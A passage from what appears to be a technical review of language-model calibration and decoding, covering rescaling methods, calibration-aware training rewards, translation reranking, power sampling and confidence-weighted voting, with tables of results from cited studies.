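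To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers added small sets of trainable weights to base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained these weights to predict, from a school maths question alone, the distribution of answers the original model would give. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. This supports the explanation, but it is a correlation from one model family and one set of problems. Reasoning could make answers harder to predict and also affect calibration in some other way.

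### Confidence in a model's own answers

Post-trained models usually run in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and this format could cause some of the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the format from that of post-training on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows expected calibration error, computed from the probabilities of all four options.

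| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of calibration error. Post-training therefore accounted for most of the increase in calibration error, though the size of that increase varied greatly between models.

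The researchers then showed each post-trained model a question with one of the four answers and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They put the same answer in the model's own message in one version of the prompt and in the user's message in the other. Average confidence was higher when the answer seemed to be the model's own, by 0.16 for P(true), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.27 for labels from "very low" to "very high". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. It was weak in the larger Llama model, where stated percentages rose by less than 0.02.

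Putting the answer in the user's message is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, and it lowered average calibration error by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three methods. But three-quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so almost any change that lowered confidence overall would have improved calibration. The lower error is not evidence that the models got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

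Asking for confidence did not restore the base models' calibration either. With the chat format, calibration error averaged 0.29 for P(true) and 0.61 for stated percentages, compared with 0.10 and 0.39 for the base models. Some earlier work found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. That evidently isn't true of every model and test, so a user should check both if they are available.

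### Rescaling the scores

The simplest repairs change the scores and leave the model alone. Temperature scaling uses a single softmax temperature, T, for every input:

p = softmax(z / T)

A program chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest average surprisal for the right answers in a labelled sample. A T above 1 spreads probability more evenly across the possible answers. The scaling factor in older speech recognisers works in a similar way on whole sentences.

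For a score q that an output is right, the logit is ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 2.20 for a score of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6. The best T for the ten invented outputs is about 4.7. It lowers the scores of 0.9 to 0.61 and the scores of 0.6 to 0.52, which reduces the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.05. One constant can't repair both groups, because the scores of 0.6 were already calibrated and scaling makes them too low.

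Platt scaling adds a second constant, giving q = σ(az + b). With a = 0 and b = 0.41, it assigns 0.6 to all ten outputs and removes the calibration error. Giving all the outputs the same score loses nothing in this example, because the original scores contained no information about which outputs were right.

Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors. It replaces the scores with the values that minimise the squared error on the labelled sample without ever decreasing as the original score rises. Suppose four equally large groups have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and accuracies of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The middle two accuracies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both their average accuracy, making the new scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Merging removes any distinction between the middle groups, even though in a small sample their accuracies may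 have been out of order by chance.

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the most effective of these methods on image and document classification, even though it has only one constant. For the RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the miscalibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so it can't reduce a classifier's accuracy. This holds for a single choice between options, but applying a new temperature at every token can change how longer outputs rank.

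### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Post-training can also include calibration among its goals. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, and the reward is the same whether the model states high or low confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracted the squared error from the reward:

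reward = y − (q − y)²

This reward provably favours both calibration and accuracy. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average at a stated confidence of 0.7, and 0.45 at 0.9. An answer with a 20% chance earns at most 0.04 on average. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

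Some other proper scoring rules would encourage deliberate mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even with perfectly calibrated confidence. An answer that is certain to be wrong gets a higher reward, 0, if its stated confidence is 0. The squared error avoids this because it never exceeds the reward for a right answer.

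Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other question sets. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

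| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
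| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a point. The average probability of the answer tokens had the highest AUROC there but was badly overconfident, because the model had usually chosen its answer during its reasoning. Temperature scaling might have corrected much of that overconfidence, but the comparison did not include it.

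On maths problems, the calibration reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. The separate classifier matched this ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). However, it requires running a second large model and was less well calibrated on other kinds of questions.

The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and this alone could have caused the improvement. To test this, Damani and colleagues gave the same analysis prompt to the model trained only for correctness. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis and used less than half as many tokens. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward.

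In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, members of the same group (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to questions with several plausible answers. They trained a model to list three answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one medical example, the model listed tuberculosis at 0.4, pneumonia at 0.3 and bronchitis at 0.3. If exactly one diagnosis can be right, the confidence that the list contains it is the sum, 1.0. If several can be right independently, the confidence that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.71.

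Puri and colleagues report better calibration for whole lists than they got from models trained to give one answer. On the medical questions, the lists contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 across three separate samples from a single-answer model trained with the calibration reward. But the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%. The method is therefore better suited to a doctor who wants possibilities to investigate than to a program that acts on one answer.

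Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, calibrated the judge that provides the reward. The judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, estimated the probability that a maths answer was right without seeing the reference answer. They corrected these estimates with Platt scaling, then used them as rewards to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% from training with the reference answers. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points. Calibrated confidence can therefore be useful in training, but these results don't show whether the smaller model's own confidence became better calibrated.

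### Held-out data and new kinds of questions

Repairing calibration requires labelled outputs that the model was not trained on, because a model is often more accurate and more confident on its training data. Testing the repair requires another set of labelled outputs, used for neither training nor repair. In the ten-output example, replacing each score with the accuracy of its group makes the calibration error on those ten outputs zero by construction, so that result is no evidence that the error will be low on new outputs.

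Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting data and the data the system will score come from the same distribution. In practice they often differ, and calibration then seems to suffer more than discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. When the model was trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic, code and story completion, its predictions could still help separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but they were poorly calibrated. The calibration reward had a similar limit. The calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other sets, where the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

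Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge to score a model's answers during training. They had fitted the two constants in the judge's confidence correction on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. On 25,600 answers produced during training on a mixture of problems, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the token probabilities of the same underlying model. But the corrected judge was overconfident on hard problems. When they trained only on problems that the smaller model usually failed, its average confidence was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17.

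In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared sampling six answers to one question with sampling one answer to each of six paraphrases. They report that paraphrasing improved "calibration" without reducing accuracy. However, they used AUROC, which measures discrimination (how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones), so the result doesn't show whether the confidence matched the accuracy.

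Testing a repair on different data gives a better idea of how well it will hold up. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares temperature scaling with methods that retrain the model, and some of its tests evaluate each method on a different set of open questions from the one used to fit it. A user with a specific task can instead label a sample of the model's outputs on that task. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that about 100 labels were enough to fit their judge's correction, but measuring the remaining error takes more. If the true accuracy in a bin is 0.8, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.13 with 10 labels in the bin and 0.04 with 100. So 100 labels would usually reveal a gap as large as the one on the hard maths problems, but not one of two or three points.

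## Ranking candidates by their probability

Statistical translation systems were well suited to reranking because they already produced lists of thousands of candidates for each input. Ueffing and Ney tested whether their word confidence scores could pick better translations from these lists than the system's own score did.

### Adding word confidences to the system's score

The test used European Parliament speeches translated from Spanish into English, with up to 15,000 candidates per sentence. A program computed the phrase-table confidence of every word in a candidate and derived two scores for the whole sentence. One was the product of the word confidences. The other was the lowest of them, since one very low value suggests a mistake even if the rest of the sentence is good. The program then combined these with the scores the system already used:

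total(E) = λ₁ log h₁(E) + λ₂ log h₂(E) + …

Here each h is one score for candidate E, and each λ is a weight. Suppose two candidates have log scores of −10.0 and −10.3 from the translation system, and their word confidences multiply to 0.45 and 0.65. With a weight of 1 on both scores, the totals are −10.80 and −10.73, so the second candidate wins. Lowering the weight on the word confidences to 0.5 changes the totals to −10.40 and −10.52, so the first wins. Ueffing and Ney chose the weights that gave the highest BLEU on separate development data.

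| Scores used | BLEU, ignoring capitals | BLEU, counting capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Translation system | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| System and word confidences | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| System and three other models | 46.6 | 45.9 |
| System, three other models and word confidences | 47.2 | 46.2 |

The three other models were IBM model 1, a larger language model and a model of omitted words. Word confidences alone improved BLEU almost as much as these three together, and adding them to the three gave a further gain. The system with the three other models had already come first in an evaluation in March 2005, so word confidences improved a system that was already strong. The word error rate hardly changed, falling from 40.9% to 40.8% with word confidences alone, probably because the weights were tuned for BLEU.

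The phrase table can add information even though the translation system already uses it. The system scores a candidate by one way of dividing it into phrases, while the confidence score adds up all the phrase pairs that could have produced each word.

### Long and short candidates

A neural model gives every candidate a sequence probability, so a program can rank candidates without another model. But sequence probability tends to be higher for short candidates. For example, a candidate with four tokens at a probability of 0.6 each has a sequence probability of about 0.13, while one with ten tokens at 0.75 each has a sequence probability of about 0.06.

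| Candidate | Sum of log probabilities | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Four tokens at 0.6 | −2.04 | −0.51 |
| Ten tokens at 0.75 | −2.88 | −0.29 |

The short candidate has the higher sum, and the long one has the higher average. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) describes choosing the highest average as the most straightforward way to pick among several sampled answers. However, a model can raise an answer's average by adding predictable text. If the short candidate continued with six more tokens at 0.99 each, perhaps by repeating itself, its average would rise to −0.21 and it would rank above the long candidate, even though its four doubtful tokens would be no more probable than before.

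Averaging leaves other problems in place. In *HEAD-QA v2*, Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) tested models on 12,751 multiple-choice questions from Spanish exams for health professionals. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 54% of the English questions right when they picked the option with the highest average log probability, and 83% when they listed the options and asked the model to choose. They attribute the gap partly to scoring each option separately, which prevents the model from comparing and eliminating options. Competition between different wordings, which Holtzman and colleagues described, may also have contributed.

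### When the most probable output is a bad one

Neural translation often gets worse when the program searches harder for the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. Beam search usually finds more probable translations with a larger beam size, which is the number of partial translations it keeps. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, reports that one English–German model's BLEU score was highest at a beam size of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short.

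*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a method that always finds the most probable translation. The program abandons a partial translation once its log probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. This never discards the most probable translation, because every further token lowers the total. Stahlberg and Byrne used the program to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. In the table, a search error is a sentence for which a search method missed the most probable translation, and the length ratio compares the output's length with that of the reference translation.

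| Search method | BLEU | Length ratio | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that for more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty, containing only the marker that ends a sentence. Suppose that marker has a probability of only 0.0001 at the first step, a log probability of −9.2. A good translation of 20 tokens at 0.75 each scores −5.8 and ranks above the empty one, but a good translation of 40 such tokens scores −11.5 and ranks below it. This fits their results, since the empty translation ranked first for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, it was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences.

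Ordinary beam search avoids the problem by accident. At the first step, many tokens are more probable than the end marker, so the search discards the empty translation even when it is the most probable output overall.

Stahlberg and Byrne tried to prevent very short translations by requiring each to be more than a quarter as long as the source, but many were still only 30% to 50% as long. Length normalisation worked much better, raising the BLEU of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 on the 48% of sentences for which they could complete these slower searches.

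Beam search without normalisation scored 37.0 on the same sentences, and Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation does not fix the underlying fault in the model. But beam search with normalisation scored 36.3, so exact search no longer did worse than beam search when both used the average. When they gave exact search the length of the reference translation, it scored 37.9. Length therefore seems to cause most of the damage, at least for this model.

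The most probable output is a safer choice when there is only one correct wording. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) describes a system from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that reranked 17 candidates for each task. Choosing the most likely candidate lowered the word error rate of its transcripts by 24.9 points, while perfect choices would have lowered it by 32.1. The same rule made summaries and answers to questions much worse. The original error rate must have been at least 32%, so some of the transcripts were probably very bad and easy to reject. The gains were consistent for English and Chinese but not for German and Italian.

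### How recalibration affects a ranking

Temperature scaling and similar repairs can make scores match accuracy, but they can't help choose the best candidate if they only change the final score. Such a repair applies the same increasing function to every candidate's score, so the order stays the same. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 might become 0.7, 0.6 and 0.45. Isotonic regression can produce ties, but it can't reverse the order of two candidates.

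Recalibration can change which candidate is chosen when a program does more with the score than sort by it. In a weighted sum like the one Ueffing and Ney used, changing the scale of one score changes its influence on the total. Recalibrating scores from different sources separately can also change the choice. If translations that one system scores at 0.9 are good 60% of the time, and translations that another scores at 0.8 are good 75% of the time, recalibration reverses their order.

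Changing the softmax temperature at every token, by contrast, can reorder complete outputs. Suppose a model answers "Bonn" with probability 0.4 and otherwise starts with "New", followed by "York" or "Delhi" with equal probability. The table compares a token temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and normalises at every step, with squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and normalising once.

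| Answer | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Complete answers squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| New York | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| New Delhi | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

"Bonn" goes from first place to last when the temperature changes at each token. For a temperature T, with α = 1/T, the new log probability of an output s is:

log p_T(s) = α log p(s) − Σ log Z_t

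Z_t = Σ p(v | text so far)^α, over every token v in the vocabulary

The first term keeps the original order. The second depends on the path, because Z_t is close to 1 where one token dominates and much smaller where the probability is spread out. After "Bonn" there is only one way to continue, so Z is 1. After "New" there are two, so Z is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the probability of both longer answers. At low temperatures, the division therefore favours outputs that pass through steps where the probability is spread out.

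A program that needs both a ranking and calibrated scores can avoid this by ranking with the original probabilities and then correcting the final score. If the token temperature has to change, the new ranking should be tested separately.

### Power sampling

Raising the probability of each complete answer to a power, as in the last column of the table, gives the power distribution:

p_α(s | x) = p(s | x)^α / Σ p(s′ | x)^α, over all possible outputs s′

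Raising each output's probability to a power α and renormalizing gives a new distribution. It equals the original when α = 1 and concentrates on the most probable output as α grows. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from this distribution to improve a language model's reasoning without training or an answer checker. They also proved that lowering the token temperature does not produce the same distribution.

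Nobody can compute the sum over all possible outputs, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two outputs' probabilities. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old | new) / q(new | old))

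where q is the probability of proposing one version when starting from the other. With α = 4, a version half as probable as the old one has a first factor of only 1/16. The program repeats this ten times before the model adds the next block. With enough repetitions, the results would follow the power distribution exactly.

The next table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The last column shows results for versions of the models that Karan and Du trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems.

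| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
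| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling beat low-temperature sampling in all six rows and came close to reinforcement learning on maths. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, gave more than 60% of the improvement on MATH500 for each model. Power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later versions are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports running 7 to 40 times faster than the original at similar accuracy, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a method that is typically 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than standard decoding.

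These programs probably don't sample from the power distribution. Power-SMC writes many texts in parallel, gives each a weight, and periodically replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran it with 64 texts. Within 64 tokens, the weights were so uneven that only about eight texts still had meaningful weight, and by the end the remaining texts all came from six beginnings. They also found that the original algorithm decided whether to accept a rewrite almost entirely by whether the new version was more probable.

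To test whether the power distribution mattered, Talwar and colleagues tried a much simpler method. It samples several texts at a low temperature, regularly keeping and copying the most probable beginnings, and it largely reproduced the gains of Power-SMC. They then trained models to match the power distribution. The trained models matched it much more closely than sampling did, but accuracy improved beyond low-temperature sampling only when the model was already fairly well suited to the task. The benefit therefore seems to come from selecting probable text.

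*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports better results from training. Its method raised accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23 points over the untrained model at the same temperature, and by 2.4 points over published power sampling with 64 candidates. The 2.4-point gain is more informative, because low temperature alone added 8 to 19 points on this test in Karan and Du's results.

A more serious difficulty is that the gains may not extend to harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the original algorithm with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on three base models. The algorithm added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH500, but two Qwen3 models showed no consistent gain on the AIME, a much harder competition. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 20.0% to 16.7% on the 2024 problems and from 20.8% to 20.4% on the 2025 problems. Across the AIME tests, the share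 of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that searches for probable text can easily produce it.

Zhang and colleagues also let the 4-billion-parameter base model write on its own, except where a version trained by reinforcement learning ranked a different token first. In those places they used the trained model's token. This changed about 4% of the tokens on 120 AIME problems and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Using the base model's top token in the same places, after the same opening word, recovered much less. So on these problems, the base model's preferred tokens were often wrong at the points that most affected the results.

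Power sampling can also make a wrong answer the most likely one when the right answer has several derivations. Suppose the right answer has three derivations with probability 0.15 each, for a total of 0.45, and a wrong answer has a single derivation with probability 0.30. Raising each derivation's probability to the fourth power makes the wrong answer more than five times as likely as the right one. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) tested this on nine combinations of models and question sets, taking the most common of eight answers each time. Switching to power sampling lowered accuracy in seven of them, by up to 18.5 points.

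They also point out that the same exponent has very different effects on different questions. With α = 4, if the natural-log probabilities of two answers differ by 1, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 20. If they differ by 10, the ratio grows by a factor of about ten trillion. So an exponent that barely affects one question can leave another with effectively only one possible answer.

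### Comparing probability and correctness at four levels

All these methods depend on an assumption that a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), states openly: among the possible continuations of one prompt, the more probable ones tend to be correct more often. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested it on 14 models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, half of them base models and half post-trained. They used up to 500 prompts each from MATH500, HumanEval and four other benchmarks:

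- GPQA, for graduate-level science.
- MMLU, from which they took questions on algebra, anatomy and astronomy.
- MedQA, for medical exam questions.
- IFEval, for following instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

Four of the study's eight decoding methods, including low-temperature sampling, change the probabilities at each token. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling allows only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and ε-sampling allows only tokens with a probability above ε. The other four, beam search, *Scalable Power Sampling*, Power-SMC, and best-of-N, look for probable complete outputs. Best-of-N here samples N outputs and keeps the most probable.

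Zenn and Geiping then compared probability with correctness at four levels.

| Level | What stays the same | What varies | Link between probability and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a data set | Model, data set, method and setting | The prompt | Usually positive |
| Within a prompt | The same, and also the prompt | Repeated responses | Around zero on average, except on MATH500 |
| Within a method | Model, data set and method | The method's setting | Positive about as often as negative |
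| Across methods | Model and data set | The decoding method | Inconsistent |

For the first level, Zenn and Geiping sorted the outputs by log probability into ten equally large groups and correlated each group's average log probability with its accuracy. The correlation was almost perfect for Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500 and positive but weaker on four of the other benchmarks. Averaging within groups strengthens these correlations because it removes much of the variation between individual outputs. Rank correlations for the individual outputs showed the same pattern but were less extreme. They also changed little when Zenn and Geiping divided the log probability by length, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

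The decoding method hardly mattered at this level, but the data set and the type of model did. On IFEval, the correlation was negative, often strongly, for base models and slightly positive for post-trained ones. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models have seen few examples of following instructions, or can't distinguish likely text that follows the instructions from likely text that breaks them. For instance, if a prompt asks for a description without commas, a base model may assign a higher probability to an ordinary description with commas.

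Probability was also more informative where the model was more accurate, which limits its use on tasks a model does badly. Across data sets and methods, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of the link was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. However, the results cluster by data set and there were only six data sets, so something else about them could be responsible.

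Zenn and Geiping were surprised that probability correlated with correctness more consistently in post-trained models than in base models, because base models are supposed to be better calibrated. But the correlation measures whether more probable outputs are correct more often, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. Post-training could easily improve discrimination while damaging calibration.

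Among 32 responses to the same prompt, the link between probability and quality mostly disappeared. More probable responses were better for some prompts and worse for others, with correlations spread evenly around zero. Only MATH500 had a clearly positive average correlation. The correlation tended to be higher for prompts that the model usually answered correctly, though the values overlapped a great deal with those for other prompts.

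The difference between these two levels probably comes from the difficulty of the prompts. A model tends to assign high probability to a right answer to an easy question and low probability to a wrong answer to a hard one, so comparing the two probabilities shows which question was harder. Two answers to the same question share its difficulty, so their probabilities may differ mainly because of length or wording. Sequence probability is therefore more useful for deciding which questions' answers to check than for choosing an answer to one question.

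This also helps explain the mixed results of power sampling. Karan and Du's clearest evidence included MATH500, the one benchmark where more probable responses to the same prompt were usually better. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from power sampling on the AIME problems, which their base models mostly got wrong.

At the third level, Zenn and Geiping changed the settings of each method, for instance by increasing N from 8 to 32 in best-of-N. The new settings almost always produced more probable outputs, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. At the fourth level, they compared the best setting of each method with sampling at a temperature of 0.25. The power samplers reliably found more probable outputs, but no method was reliably more accurate across models and data sets. Someone choosing a decoding method therefore has to measure its accuracy on the intended task rather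 than rely on the probability of its outputs.

In their beam search, the software ranked outputs by average log probability. Much as the padding example suggests, it produced unusually long outputs that had lower total probability and were often less accurate. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how well searching for the highest total probability works.

The study also limited outputs to 3,072 tokens and turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, which often reached that limit before giving an answer. The results may not hold for larger models or for models that reason at length.

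Zenn and Geiping also trained Qwen3 base models on outputs selected for high probability. This often helped on MATH500 and gave mixed results elsewhere. In another test, they sampled several answers to each question at a low temperature and took a vote. Weighting each answer's vote by its probability often did worse than counting every vote equally.

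## Ranking candidates by confidence and agreement together

Zenn and Geiping's results suggest that, among ten answers to one question, there is little reason to choose the one the model gave the highest probability. Agreement among the answers is a second kind of evidence. If eight of the ten agree, the model probably gives that answer a large share of its total probability, even if no single wording of it is very probable. Some methods use only this agreement, and others also weight each output by a confidence score.

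### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding keeps the candidate that is closest, on average, to all the others. It applies to whole outputs the idea of risk that confusion networks apply to words. A program samples N outputs, measures the difference L between each pair, and picks the candidate y with the lowest value of

R(y) = (1/N) Σ L(y, y′), over the samples y′

The formula contains no probabilities because more probable outputs already appear more often among the samples. In an N-best list, each output appears only once, so the program weights each y′ by its posterior probability.

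The table shows four invented translations of one sentence. L is the number of word edits needed to turn one translation into another, and the last column averages over the other three candidates.

| Candidate | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. the train leaves at nine | – | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 |
| 2. the train departs at nine | 1 | – | 2 | 5 | 2.67 |
| 3. the train leaves at nine o'clock | 1 | 2 | – | 6 | 3.00 |
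| 4. nine trains are leaving | 5 | 5 | 6 | – | 5.33 |

The first candidate ranks highest. The fourth is the shortest, so it might well have the highest sequence probability, but it has almost nothing in common with the rest.

The result depends on how the program measures difference. If it counts word edits, replacing "leaves" with "departs" is one error, the same as replacing "nine" with "ten". A trained metric that compares meanings can score these cases differently, but it has to run on every pair, and 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs. The method also favours typical outputs, so an excellent but unusual translation tends to rank low.

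### Voting over final answers

If L is 0 when two final answers match and 1 when they differ, the candidates with the lowest risk are those with the most common answer. Choosing one of them is majority voting, also called self-consistency. The model writes out its reasoning several times, and a program extracts the final answers and counts them.

A vote estimates the total probability of an answer over all the ways of reaching it, so a right answer with several derivations can win even if the single most probable text is wrong. But if a wrong answer has the largest total, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. Voting also requires a way to compare answers automatically, which rules out most essays, translations and computer programs.

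Voting over many samples takes a lot of computation. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that going from one reasoning trace (the full text of one attempt) to 512 per question raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2025 AIME from 68% to 82%, but used 100 million more tokens. Weighting the votes can give the same accuracy with fewer samples. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time. A plain vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than ten are enough if right answers count twice as much as wrong ones.

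### Votes weighted by confidence

Suppose a model answers a question five times. Three of the answers are 12, with confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and two are 15, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. The winning answer depends on how the program turns confidence into votes.

| Weight of each vote | Total for 12 | Total for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 2 |
| Confidence | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Softmax of confidence, temperature 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
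| Softmax of confidence, temperature 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Taubenfeld and colleagues use the softmax version:

weight of sample i = exp(c_i / T) / Σ exp(c_j / T), over all samples j

A very high temperature T makes the weights equal, which gives a plain vote, while a very low T gives nearly all the weight to the most confident sample. The best T depends on the scale of the scores, so Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned it for each model and type of score, using a tenth of their labelled questions.

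They tested nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and two sets of more general questions. In the next table, discrimination is how often a right response scores higher than a wrong response to the same question. They measured calibration error after temperature scaling. The last column shows how many samples a plain vote needs to match a weighted vote over ten samples.

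| Score | Calibration error | Discrimination within a question | Equivalent plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(true) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

With P(true), ten samples gave the same accuracy as a plain vote over 18.6 samples, so the method needed 46% fewer samples. At equal sample counts, it raised accuracy by only about 1.1% relative to the plain vote. Accuracy rises slowly once a vote has ten samples, so the plain vote needs many more samples to match even a small gain.

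The best-calibrated of the four scores was the least useful. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that a score that reflects only how hard a question is can be perfectly calibrated and still give every answer to that question the same weight. None of the four scores separated right from wrong answers to the same question very well.

Without rescaling, the saving with P(true) fell from 46% to 32%. This may help explain why Zenn and Geiping found that votes weighted by probability often did worse than equal votes. The probabilities of two long responses can differ by a factor of billions, so without rescaling, a single response can decide the vote.

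Taubenfeld and colleagues also had two doctoral students look for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses, without seeing the scores or the right answers. The students found such signs in 67% of the responses with low confidence relative to other answers to the same question, and in 33% of those with high confidence. Missing calculations were more common in the low-confidence responses, but wavering between several options was not.

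### Self-certainty

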